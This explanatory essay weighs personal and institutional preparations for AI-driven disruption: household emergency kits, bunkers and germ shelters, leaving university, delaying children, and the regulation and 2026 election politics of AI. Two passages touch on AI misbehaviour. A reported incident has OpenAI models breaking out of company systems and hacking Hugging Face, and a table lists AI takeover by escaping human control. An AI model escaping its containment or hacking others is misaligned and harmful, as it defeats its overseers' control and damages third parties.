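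Disruption from a cyberattack on a single company can last much longer. Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks after an attack in 2025, but its customers could shop elsewhere. For this kind of failure, a household needs a second way to pay, communicate and reach its records more than extra food. Severe weather is still the better reason to store food and water, as the Cabinet Office's announcement implies. AI could change this if it let attackers disable many utilities at once, faster than engineers could restore them by hand.

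### The steps and their costs

The table gives rough costs for a British family of four, using round prices for ordinary goods.

| Step | Money | Time | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 litres of bottled water | £12 | 30 minutes | Burst mains, storms, an attack on a water company |
| Three days of food that needs no cooking | £40 | 30 minutes | Power cuts, closed shops |
| Radio, torch, batteries and a phone power bank | £55 | 1 hour | Power and phone failures |
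| £100 in notes and coins | About £4 a year in lost interest | 10 minutes | Failure of card payments |
| Second current account | Usually free | 1 hour | Bank outage, fraud, frozen account |
| Offline copies of files | £60 | 3 hours | Ransomware, broken computer, lost account |
| Family password | Free | 10 minutes | Fraud with a cloned voice |
| Registering a vulnerable person with utilities | Free | 20 minutes | Loss of power, gas or water |

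The water allows each person three litres a day for drinking, with almost nothing for washing. A family can save most of the £12 by filling clean bottles from the tap and changing the water regularly. The food adds little to their spending if they store what they normally eat and replace it as they use it. Stored food also helps when shops have food but can't keep it cold. In October, a cyberattack on French supermarket chains warmed the refrigerators in hundreds of stores, and staff had to throw away the spoiled food.

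A radio can receive official news after the internet and mobile networks fail. An ordinary power bank charges a phone about four times, which is enough for one careful person for three days. A pack like Palfrey's stores roughly four times as much energy and can cost £200 or more. It could run a refrigerator for around six hours, so it wouldn't save the food in a three-day power cut. But it could be worth far more than its price to someone with a small electric medical device.

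Cash helped many people in April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day and many shops couldn't take cards. A second bank account is more convenient than a large amount of cash, but it needs money in it and a working card. It should also be with a different banking group, because brands in the same group can share computers. Even separate banks may depend on the same supplier. Cavaglieri reports in *5 reasons you need a backup bank account* that an outage at Google Cloud in October affected several British banks at once.

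Suppose each of two banks is out of action on 1% of days. If their faults are unrelated, both will fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. If half of each bank's faults come from a shared supplier, both will fail on about one day in 200, so a second account only halves the number of days without a working bank. Cash helps on some of the remaining days, but neither cash nor a second account helps someone whose benefit claim is held up in a government computer system.

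A second account is worth having even without a cyberattack, because banks also freeze accounts and replace cards after fraud. In a survey by the consumer group Which?, 48% of adults had only one current account and 47% had two or more. About a quarter of those with several said they kept them to guard against outages or frozen accounts. So roughly one adult in eight had already followed Narayan's advice for the reason he gives, and many others had a second account for other reasons.

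Offline copies also protect against ordinary accidents. Madhavapeddy describes a man who lost access to his Google account because of a false fraud alert while using an AI coding tool. Madhavapeddy thinks the man got it back only because his complaint attracted attention. If he had kept copies of important documents and photographs on a drive, he would still have had those files, though not his email address. The family should unplug the drive after each backup, because ransomware, which scrambles files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them, can reach any drive connected to the computer.

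A family password helps check who is calling when a relative seems to be in trouble and needs money at once. Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording, but a fraudster who has only the voice won't know the password. The family should agree on it in person and keep it out of messages that a hacker could read. It works only if a frightened parent remembers to ask for it. A parent who forgets the password can hang up and ring the relative's usual number.

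Joining the Priority Services Register is free and could matter more than anything else in the table. Gas, water and electricity companies use it to find customers who may need extra help in an emergency, such as older people, families with small children and anyone who depends on medical equipment at home. People can also register a neighbour or parent who gives permission. Without registration, a company may not know whom to help first, but registration doesn't guarantee help because the company also needs enough staff, bottled water and generators.

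*5 Ways To Prepare For a Real Everything Breakdown* (Newman, 2026) adds being fit enough to walk home from work and knowing how to read a paper map. Some New Yorkers walked 15 miles home on 11 September 2001.

### Testing the budget of a week and a few hundred pounds

Together, the steps in the table cost about £170, excluding the £100 that the family keeps as cash, and take six to seven hours. The budget of a few hundred pounds suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum is therefore ample for this kind of disruption, and some of it could go on things the table leaves out, such as respirators for a pandemic. The week of preparation suggested there looks too long.

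If the family values its time at £15 an hour, a 40-hour week of preparation costs £600, twice the £300 spent on supplies. If good preparation would save them the equivalent of £1,000 in a serious disruption, the total of £900 is worth spending only if they think the chance of needing it is at least 90%. The steps in the table cost about £270 including time, so they are worthwhile if that chance is at least 27% over the years the supplies last. Over ten years, that is about 3% a year, and storms and ordinary faults already account for part of it.

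The £1,000 is a guess, and it would be much too low for a family with a newborn or someone on home oxygen. At £5,000, even the full week of supplies would be worth buying if the chance of needing them were above 18%. But most families should take the free steps first, then buy the food and water, and buy more only if they can name a particular need.

The same reasoning applies to storing more than three days' worth. Seven more days of food and water would cost about £120 and bring the family to the ten days Germany recommends. The family would eventually eat the food, but it would need room for another 84 litres of water, and far fewer emergencies last ten days than three. Someone in a house in a remote valley has more reason to store ten days' worth than someone in a small flat near several shops.

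Newman spent time with committed preppers around New York, many of whom had lived through Hurricane Sandy. He decided that storing months of supplies and planning for every possibility would leave no time for anything else he enjoyed. The preppers may have enjoyed preparing more than he did. If so, it was partly a hobby, and the hours were less of a sacrifice for them.

### Whether campaigns and kits work

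Governments recommend emergency kits, but there is little evidence that they help. In *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits* (2016), the nursing researcher Tara Heagele searched for studies of whether people with kits fare better in disasters and found no good evidence either way. Stored water clearly helps someone who has none, but relief workers may arrive before a family needs its supplies, or a flood may force the family to leave them behind. People who assemble kits may also fare better because they were richer and healthier to begin with.

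Researchers know more about how to get people to prepare. In *Improving Latino Disaster Preparedness Using Social Networks* (2009), David Eisenman and colleagues randomly assigned 231 Latino residents of Los Angeles County either to small discussion groups led by a community health worker or to receive printed material by post. Three months later, among those who had started without emergency water, about 93% of the discussion group reported having some, compared with 67% of the postal group. People in the discussion group were also more likely to report having stored food and agreed on how their family would keep in touch.

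Every participant received one of the two forms of help, so the trial can't show how many would have prepared without any. Participants also reported their own supplies, and people who have just attended a class on storing water may be reluctant to admit they have none. The difference between the groups is still large enough to suggest that a conversation persuades more people than a leaflet.

"Be Ready" relies partly on radio and social media advertising, which is more like the leaflet than the discussion group. But more than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations have agreed to spread the message through their own networks. These organisations may achieve more than the advertisements if their staff talk to people face to face.

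The government plans to expand the campaign gradually, so it could measure the effect of face-to-face visits by choosing at random which areas get them first. It could then compare the areas by how many households have supplies and how many call for help in the next storm. Researchers should ask to see the supplies where they can, because people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, as Gallup's polls showed in 1999.

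Trust also affects whether people follow official advice. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk at Carnegie Mellon University, told John that the federal government can't take Americans' trust for granted. If a government discourages people from buying food and turns out to be wrong, they will be harder to persuade in the next emergency. Vance could have avoided this risk by repeating the usual advice to keep a few days' supplies, without predicting whether anyone would need them.

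### Poor households and sudden buying

For a family that uses a food bank, £52 is a lot to spend on a reserve of food and water, and they may have nowhere dry to store it. Such families also have less to fall back on if the shops close or a benefit payment is late. The Cabinet Office consulted charities that work with food bank users and people in insecure housing, and made many of the steps free. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, limited the advice to "those who can follow" it, and hopes their preparations will free up emergency services to help everyone else.

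Storing water at home could help households that have none a lot. Suppose a storm cuts off the water in a town of 10,000 households, and crews can deliver bottles to 3,000 of them. If nobody has stored water and the crews can't tell who needs it most, each household has a 30% chance of a delivery. If 6,000 households have their own water and don't ask for more, the other 4,000 each have a 75% chance. A thousand households still get nothing, so the town needs more crews or more stored water.

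The government could also give poor households the supplies. A £50 box for each of 900,000 households would cost £45 million before delivery, as much as ministers had set aside for fighting wildfires. Giving out the boxes would probably do more good than persuading the same number of better-off families to buy a second week's food, because the first few days' supplies matter most.

The timing of purchases also matters. Suppose the town's shops sell 1,000 packs of water a week and keep a week's stock. If 3,000 extra households each want a pack on the same afternoon, at least 2,000 of them go without, and so do some regular customers. If the same households buy over 12 weeks, the shops need only 250 more packs a week, which they can easily order. A calm three-year campaign spreads out purchases better than a newspaper article published the week after several banks have failed.

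Shops hold little spare stock, so a family can contribute to a shortage without being greedy. Buying an extra tin or two each week in normal times avoids this, and is cheaper than paying for delivery in a panic. People who can't afford to buy ahead are the most likely to find the shelves empty.

### What cannot be done family by family

Mukunda thinks American families showed more foresight in November than their government has. But his column is about climate change, which he argues can't "be addressed family by family". Even a family that has stored water for a flood can't build a sea wall. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each dollar spent on flood protection would prevent $3 to $4 of damage over 30 years, but politicians have called such spending unaffordable. Meanwhile, American companies are investing about 3% of national output in AI.

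His historical example is the Thames, which served as London's main sewer. Cholera killed 14,137 Londoners in 1849 and 10,738 in 1854, while Parliament argued over who should pay for new sewers, which no household could have built alone. In the hot summer of 1858, the smell reached Parliament, and within 18 days its members passed a law that let the city borrow £3 million for the work and repay it through a tax on Londoners.

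A family also can't repair software such as PHP, test a bank's updates or replace the FAA's old equipment. After the November failure, the FAA switched off the function that had flooded its network, both on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. That change protects every passenger from a repeat of the same fault, while a three-day supply of food would not have kept a traveller from missing the flight.

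Companies could also make hurried repairs safer by testing them on a full copy of their systems. In the earlier example, a company facing a 0.5% daily chance of a break-in had an expected loss of £50,000 if it installed a repair untested and £260,000 if it tested the repair for five days first. If a copy let it finish testing in half a day, the expected loss would fall to £35,000. That is only £15,000 less per repair than installing it untested, which may not cover the cost of the copy. Customers would also have fewer days without their money or email, but the company has no reason to count that benefit unless a regulator requires it to or customers can claim compensation.

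## Large personal changes: shelters, leaving university, children and worry

Some people who worry about AI have done far more than store three days of food. Rob Price reported in Business Insider on AI workers who built shelters against engineered disease, spent their savings or reordered their relationships. Others have left university or are putting off having children. These choices require giving up much more than an emergency kit does and are harder to reverse, so they depend much more on people's forecasts about AI being right.

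### Bunkers and filtered air

The best-known shelters belong to the very rich. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, says he owns a former missile base 200 feet underground, but he recommends only three days of water and food for everyone else (Technopolis News, *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is reportedly building a vast shelter in Hawaii (Taylor, *How to survive the apocalypse, according to the world's best doomsday preppers*, 2026), which he has called a "little shelter" (Harrison Dupré, *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, 2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks.

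Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. According to Fortune (2025), he expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. He was therefore planning for danger from other people, which a bunker might reduce, rather than for an AI that kills everyone.

Billionaires' bunkers are poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. For someone worth $1 billion, spending $39,000 is like a household worth $200,000 spending about $8, and people often spend $8 on things they don't expect to need.

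In *Last Line of Defense*, Horn describes a very different kind of shelter, an inflatable room that keeps out germs. A household could buy one for $39,000, and Horn has started a company to make them. The room is designed to protect against mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one of the two. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and crops. Nobody has made such bacteria, but AI could help someone do it sooner. Horn worries most about terrorists, but also about laboratory leaks.

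The shelter is a plastic bubble that stands inside a garage, barn or large living room. A fan draws air through several high-grade filters, one after another, and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside. If the plastic has a small hole, clean air blows out through it, which keeps germs from drifting in. A strong gust of wind could overcome that pressure, so the bubble needs a building around it.

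To calculate how good the filters must be, Horn takes the worst air on record, a dust storm with about 10 million bacteria per cubic metre, and assumes that the storm lasts all year. Four people need at most 160 cubic metres of air a day, or about 58,000 a year, so roughly $6 \times 10^{11}$ bacteria would reach the filters, which Horn rounds up to $10^{12}$. Horn also assumes that a single bacterium getting through would kill everyone inside, and wants the chance of that to be no more than 1%. The filters can therefore let through no more than one bacterium in $10^{14}$.

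One filter of the required type lets through about one particle in 2,000. If every filter works equally well on whatever the last one missed, four let through one in $2000^4 = 1.6 \times 10^{13}$, which isn't quite enough, and five let through one in $3.2 \times 10^{16}$. Los Alamos researchers tested filters in series for plants that handled plutonium dust. On average one particle in $10^{12}$ got through, and at worst one in $10^{10}$. At the average rate, one of Horn's $10^{12}$ bacteria would enter the shelter during the year, and at the worst rate a hundred would. The design therefore needs better performance than the tests showed, although a year-long dust storm is an extremely pessimistic assumption.

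The rest of the shelter is less certain than the air supply. The people inside must remove up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in. They need clean water, preferably from an old underground source, and enough food to last until somebody solves the problem outside. The best protective suits Horn found let in about one particle in 50,000, so going out would be dangerous even for an hour. Horn admits that nobody knows what living this way for months would be like.

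All this protects people only from germs, not from a hostile AI or a war. A long power cut would stop the fan unless the family had its own electricity. Against most other diseases, a respirator or an ordinary room filter would give much of the same protection for a small fraction of the price.

### What the shelter would have to achieve

American regulators value a statistical life at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 13,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-13,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. By this standard, a shelter for one person is worth buying if it cuts their risk of death by at least

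$$\frac{39{,}000}{13{,}000{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

or 0.3 percentage points over the years it lasts. If it protects a family of four equally well, each person's risk has to fall by only 0.075 points.

On top of the $39,000, Horn estimates $12,000 for solar power and batteries in a sunny place, $1,200 per person for a year's food, $2,000 for a suit and $5,000 for a machine that disinfects people on their way in. This brings the total to about $59,000 for one person and $63,000 for four.

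Converting these thresholds into a probability of catastrophe requires an estimate of how often a shelter would save its owners. In an illustrative case, everyone outside the shelter dies. The owners have a 50% chance of getting inside in time, a 50% chance that the shelter works for as long as they need it, and a 25% chance that the outside world becomes survivable before their supplies run out. The shelter then saves them in one catastrophe out of 16.

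| Buyer | Necessary cut in each person's risk | Necessary chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One person, shelter only | 0.30 points | 4.8% |
| One person, fully equipped | 0.46 points | 7.3% |
| Family of four, shelter only | 0.075 points | 1.2% |
| Family of four, fully equipped | 0.12 points | 1.9% |

The 7% chance that a single person would need to believe in is hard to believe. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 thought that nobody was likely to be able to make them for at least a decade, even with a lot of money. A family that expects AI to compress decades of progress in biology into a few years could reasonably put the chance at 2%, which would justify buying by this test. But the one-in-16 figure is a guess. If the true figure is one in 100, even the family would need to think the catastrophe about 12% likely.

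It may be too generous. In *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver recalls a 2022 meeting of about 25 people with a professional interest in shelters. When Vaniver asked who would live in one or move their family into one, nobody raised a hand. The group also recognized that people have to be inside before the disease reaches them, and that some diseases spread before anyone has symptoms. A friend of Vaniver's had planned to escape any crisis by flying to New Zealand, but the country had closed its borders by the time the friend looked for flights during COVID-19. A bubble in the garage is easier to reach, but its owners would still have to leave their jobs and seal themselves in while the danger was uncertain.

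Many people can reduce their risk of dying more cheaply. An American motorcyclist has roughly a 0.065% chance of dying in a crash each year. Giving up riding for five years therefore reduces the risk of dying by about as much as the $39,000 shelter would need to reduce it to be worth the price for one person. Giving up riding also saves money and doesn't depend on any forecast about biology.

Horn thinks most effort should go into preventing mirror bacteria, but works on shelters because that suits Horn's skills better. Governments could ban research that leads to mirror bacteria, and funders could refuse to pay for it, which would also protect people who have no garage to use as a shelter. Vaniver suggests a backup for humanity: a farm on an isolated island, run under strict quarantine by young people doing national service. But Vaniver expects the farm to add little, since places such as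 the Pitcairn Islands are already isolated and the first refuge matters far more than the next.

### Leaving university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She told Forbes that the way companies are developing AGI leads to human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios", as Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT. She was still publishing newsletters on AI safety in April 2026. She would normally have graduated in 2027, so the period she was worried about hasn't ended yet.

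Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been involved in the university's AI safety club, told Forbes in 2025 that if AI is about to automate your career, every year at college is a year lost from a short working life. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely", because basic problems such as reasoning errors remained unsolved. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, but the five-year period Marcus was talking about doesn't end until 2030.

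Jurković's argument barely works on his own timeline. A student who leaves university two years early for a job paying $60,000 a year will have earned $120,000 by the time their classmates graduate. In 2024, Americans with a bachelor's degree earned about $27,000 a year more than those who had started college without finishing. If the student falls behind at that rate, the $120,000 lead disappears about four and a half years after the classmates graduate. Full automation five and a half years from now would leave the student about $25,000 ahead, while automation in 14 years, roughly Erdil's median, would leave them about $200,000 behind.

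Saved tuition would improve the case for leaving. The missing degree may also cost a capable MIT student less than $27,000 a year, because people who don't finish college often have other difficulties that lower their earnings. But the calculation depends on the job, and a student who leaves without an offer gives up the degree without getting the $120,000.

Blair cared more about working to prevent the disaster than about money, and she found a job doing that. The job would also give her experience and contacts that would be useful even if AGI took decades to arrive, so a wrong forecast would harm her less than it would harm someone who dropped out to wait for the disaster.

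Students who think as she does can usually keep their place until they have something better to do. They can apply for the work they want while still enrolled, and ask for a leave of absence when they get an offer. Some universities hold a place for years, which makes leaving fairly reversible. Universities could help by making such leave easy to get and letting people return without reapplying. Students should also compare leaving with the studying they would actually do if they stayed. Someone who has stopped attending lectures to organise AI safety meetings loses less education by leaving than someone who still attends.

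On the forum LessWrong, a student who didn't enjoy a hard course asked whether to leave university because of AI (*Should i drop uni, because of AI?*). One reply advised separating the choice of a trade from the decision to leave now. This is good advice because a student with one semester left can be right to choose a trade but wrong to leave before finishing.

Far more people have changed their plans than have dropped out. Stillman (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*, discusses an August survey in which nearly a third of American students were changing their plans. One in seven American parents has already cut back on saving for college because of fears about AI and jobs, according to Prior (2026), in *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*. A parent who doubts that a degree will be worth having in 2040 could move the money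 to an ordinary savings account, where it could pay for a degree, an apprenticeship or a year without work.

### Waiting to have children

In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, Levin advises readers not to rush into having children. He writes that many women settle for the wrong partner because they fear becoming infertile. He expects advances in fertility medicine in the 2030s to make having a child in one's forties about as routine as having one in one's thirties is now.

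If Levin is wrong, the people who took his advice can't undo the delay. In 2015, Dutch researchers used a computer simulation to estimate how late couples could start trying and still have a good chance of a family. For a 90% chance of at least one child without in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a couple needs to start when the woman is no older than 32. At 37 the chance is 75%, and at 41 it is 50%. Each year's delay therefore lowers the chance by about 3 percentage points in the mid-thirties and about 6 in the late thirties. IVF can't reverse the ageing of eggs, so it moves these ages back by only one to three years, while Levin's prediction requires something like ten.

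Consider a woman who is 32 in 2026 and waits until she is 41. If $m$ is the chance that new medicine will by then have restored the odds she has today, her chance of having a child is

$$0.9m + 0.5(1-m)$$

Levin puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at more than 50%. If it is 50%, and AGI would have a 50% chance of producing a treatment she could get by 2035, then $m$ is 25% and her chance of having a child is 60%. She has given up 30 percentage points of that chance in return for nine more years without children. If $m$ is 50%, she has still given up 20 points.

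An even chance may also be optimistic. An AI might design a treatment in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it in pregnancies and see whether the children were healthy. Regulators might reasonably want to follow those children for years, and after that someone would have to pay for the treatment.

Having a child is also irreversible, and someone who isn't sure they want one, or is with the wrong partner, has good reasons to wait regardless of AGI. At 27, they can wait a few years to see how the forecasts develop and lose little. A couple aged 37 who are sure they want children may lose the chance to have them if they wait that long. Levin's advice to wait therefore best suits people who would lose little by following it.

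Freezing eggs partly protects the chance of having a child later. Researchers at New York University found that 39% of patients who came back to use their frozen eggs had a baby. Among those who froze their eggs before age 38 and thawed at least 20, 70% did. One round often costs more than $10,000 in the United States, and many women need more than one, so employers and health services can make waiting safer by paying for it. Parental leave and affordable childcare can also make waiting less necessary.

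Levin's guide urges people to spend time with elderly relatives now, because most people in their eighties and nineties won't live to benefit from longevity medicine. That is also a reason against postponing children, since a child born nine years later may never meet its great-grandparents.

The Effective Altruism Forum author who suggested a week of preparation disagrees with Levin more about children than about anything else in the guide. The author thinks having children is probably good despite the danger from AI, partly because of views in population ethics, which asks whether creating more happy lives makes the world better. The author also favours higher birth rates, but wants to think the matter through before becoming a parent.

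Some prospective parents fear bringing a child into a world that AI may soon end. Whether that is a reason not to have children depends largely on what a short life is worth. If five happy years are good for a child, an early death takes away the later years but doesn't make the first five bad. Someone who thinks parents owe any child they create a full life will disagree, and forecasts of AGI can't settle the question.

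### The 2011 doomsday experiment

People who make changes this large are usually sincere, but so are many people whose forecasts are wrong. In 2011, the economist Ned Augenblick and three colleagues tested the sincerity of followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had predicted that God would take believers to heaven on 21 May and destroy the world in October. Shortly before the May date, they offered the followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. They gave the same choice to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't name a date.

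Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few dollars more, so the followers' choice can't have been mere impatience. A person who cares only about the money should prefer $5 now if the chance $p$ that the later payment will be worthless satisfies

$$5 > (1-p) \times 500, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 99\%$$

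Offering more money hardly changed anyone's choice. The followers may have been completely certain, or they may have felt that accepting a payment due in June would betray their faith. Some of them acted on the belief at far greater cost. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000, most of his savings, on advertisements announcing the date. After October passed as well, Camping admitted he had been wrong.

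The comparison between Camping's prediction and AGI forecasts is weaker than it looks. Camping found his date by adding up numbers from the Bible, while people who forecast AGI can point to what AI systems do and check whether they are improving. Most forecasters give probabilities over many years, so their forecasts can't be refuted on a single day. Money might also stay as useful after AGI as it is now, so someone could expect AGI soon and still choose a larger payment later. Even Soares, who has stopped adding to his pension, puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at "more than 50%", which is far from 99%.

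In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. At 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to $129 in 13 years. Purely as a loan, the deal is therefore good for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of having to repay is below 129/200, or about 65%, which means a chance above about 35% of the world ending by then. He could accept the bet without being certain that the world will end, and he will still have to repay the money if it doesn't.

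Fitzpatrick's mistake is still a useful warning because he left himself nothing in case he was wrong. Someone who spends their savings because of a 60% forecast is doing the same thing with much less certainty than he had.

### Worry and the news

In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Stillman notes that teenagers and people in their twenties have more reservations than older generations. But these surveys measure opinions, and people can be concerned about AI without losing sleep over it.

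The standard diagnostic manuals have no separate category for AI anxiety. Clinicians look at whether worry about anything is persistent, hard to control and damaging to daily life, and they can treat it without deciding when AGI will arrive. AI anxiety is easily confused with harm from using AI, which has received more attention. Harrison Dupré describes people who lost jobs or marriages after becoming obsessed with chatbots, but who may not have feared AI's future at all.

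Following frightening news can itself cause stress. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, researchers surveyed about 4,700 Americans. Those who took in six or more hours of coverage a day during the following week reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. Distressed people may have sought out more coverage, so the survey can't show how much of the stress the news caused.

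An experiment gives firmer evidence, although it concerned social media as a whole. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who left gained about an hour a day and reported being slightly happier, but they also knew less about current events.

That ignorance matters only if the news would have led them to act differently. The household considering a £300 purchase gained £100 on average by waiting a year to learn whether its risk was 18% or 2%. If their time is worth £15 an hour, following AI news for an hour a day costs about £5,500 a year, and an hour a week costs £780. Half an hour a month costs £90, which is just about worthwhile for a £100 gain.

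The student choosing between a computing degree and an apprenticeship has much more at stake. If they think fast AI progress is 41% likely, they are indifferent between the two. Knowing for certain whether progress will be fast would then be worth about $51,000, which is 0.41 times the $124,000 they gain by leaving if it is. Reading can't give them that certainty, but even a slightly more accurate estimate would justify a few weeks of careful reading before they decide. Once they have one semester left, the same reading is worth much less, because hardly anything they learn would make leaving sensible.

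Knowing more doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone but gave bad advice about radiology. Docker heard about COVID-19 early but couldn't bring himself to act. People who read about AI all day may count ten articles about one event as ten pieces of evidence, and become more certain without learning anything new.

Todd's list of personal preparations on the Future of Life Institute podcast includes an information network and "information hygiene", or taking care over what one reads and believes. Someone who knows a few people with good judgement about AI can expect to hear about important developments without searching for them every evening. These people should disagree with one another about timelines, since a group that shares one forecast will pass on mostly the news that supports it. It also helps to read the original announcement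 before acting on a headline, and to decide in advance when to check for news, perhaps once a month and before any large decision.

A public body could save people much of this work. A million people who each spend an hour a week on AI news use 52 million hours a year, and most of them are trying to find out the same few things. Weather services employ specialists to monitor the weather and tell everyone else when to prepare. A similar service for AI could publish a short monthly assessment and warn households when they needed to act. People would have to trust it, which would be difficult if ministers gave a different account of the danger on the same day, as they did in Britain in October.

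## Voting, campaigning and changing career to influence institutions

A public warning service for AI is one of many preparations that only institutions can make. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list many more in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). Ordinary people can influence these preparations only indirectly, by voting, campaigning, donating or working for an organisation that has some say in them.

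### Problems that can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power companies had for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many equally able AI systems each year. If AI ever did as much research as all human scientists combined, and its output then grew at even half that rate, humans would be doing less than a tenth of all research within a year.

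Eight of the ten challenges they list are specific enough to prepare for:

| Challenge | Example | Why waiting may fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI escapes human control | It could happen before anyone has an AI they can trust to prevent it |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, drone swarms | Weapons may arrive before defences |
| Concentration of power | A leader no longer needs human soldiers | Whoever seizes power controls the later AI |
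| Damage to public reasoning | Cheap, persuasive falsehoods | Persuasive AI may arrive before AI that can counter it |
| Lock-in of values | A regime copies perfectly loyal AI officials | Nobody may be able to reverse it |
| AI agents and digital minds | Whether an AI can own property | Early laws set precedents |
| Space | A company claims asteroids | Countries may soon agree rules that last for decades |
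| Competition | Countries skip safety tests to get ahead | A country that is winning has less reason to agree to limits |

The other two are abundance, which societies could share well or badly, and problems nobody has thought of yet.

Some challenges besides AI takeover need work now. A group could use a moderately capable AI to seize a country before anyone builds a wiser one. Treaties take years to negotiate, and voters may have to wait years to replace a bad leader. A sceptic could reply that only the first challenge, preventing takeover, matters now, because the others are irrelevant if AI takes over, and AI can solve them if it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find, or in preparing much for nanotechnology.

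Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. America and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the wealth from superintelligence to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share the wealth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to let officials use the best AI models and to agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning research. Companies should decide what an AI will do if a president orders it to violate the constitution. Researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would have to organise soon, because they will lose their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

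Many of these steps waste little if the forecast is wrong. For example, a company can promise to add a safeguard only if tests find a particular danger. If the danger never appears, the company loses little beyond what it paid for the tests.

### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

Some governments have begun to test and regulate advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, and European Union law has required developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. California and New York have passed laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress hasn't passed a law requiring developers to get approval before they release a powerful model.

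The companies' own promises have had mixed results. Under its safety framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability. In August 2026 it could no longer rule out that ability in a coming model. It revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks to improve security, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, describes this alongside a report that OpenAI had broken up the team that judges such dangers, which OpenAI denies. In 2023 the company had promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team studying how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded that team in less than a year.

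Bilge also describes how OpenAI models broke out of the company's systems in the summer and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Some of the models were taking a security test and others were still in training. A law that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this, so governments also need rules for how companies handle models before release.

Governments haven't agreed on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, although one would already be useful. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the work. The main treaty governments rely on in space also still dates from 1967.

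### The November 2026 midterm elections

Americans could influence some of this on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two days later, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected Democrats to hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and more than 250 of the 435 House seats (*What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027*, 2026).

Most candidates who raised AI talked about electricity bills, jobs and corruption. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans used the issue too, and a group backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports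 that in September, voters had trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI.

Two networks of campaign groups, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and got most of its money from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending at $27.9 million by the industry side and $44.4 million by Public First and other groups that favour regulation. Another tracker, which counts differently, puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

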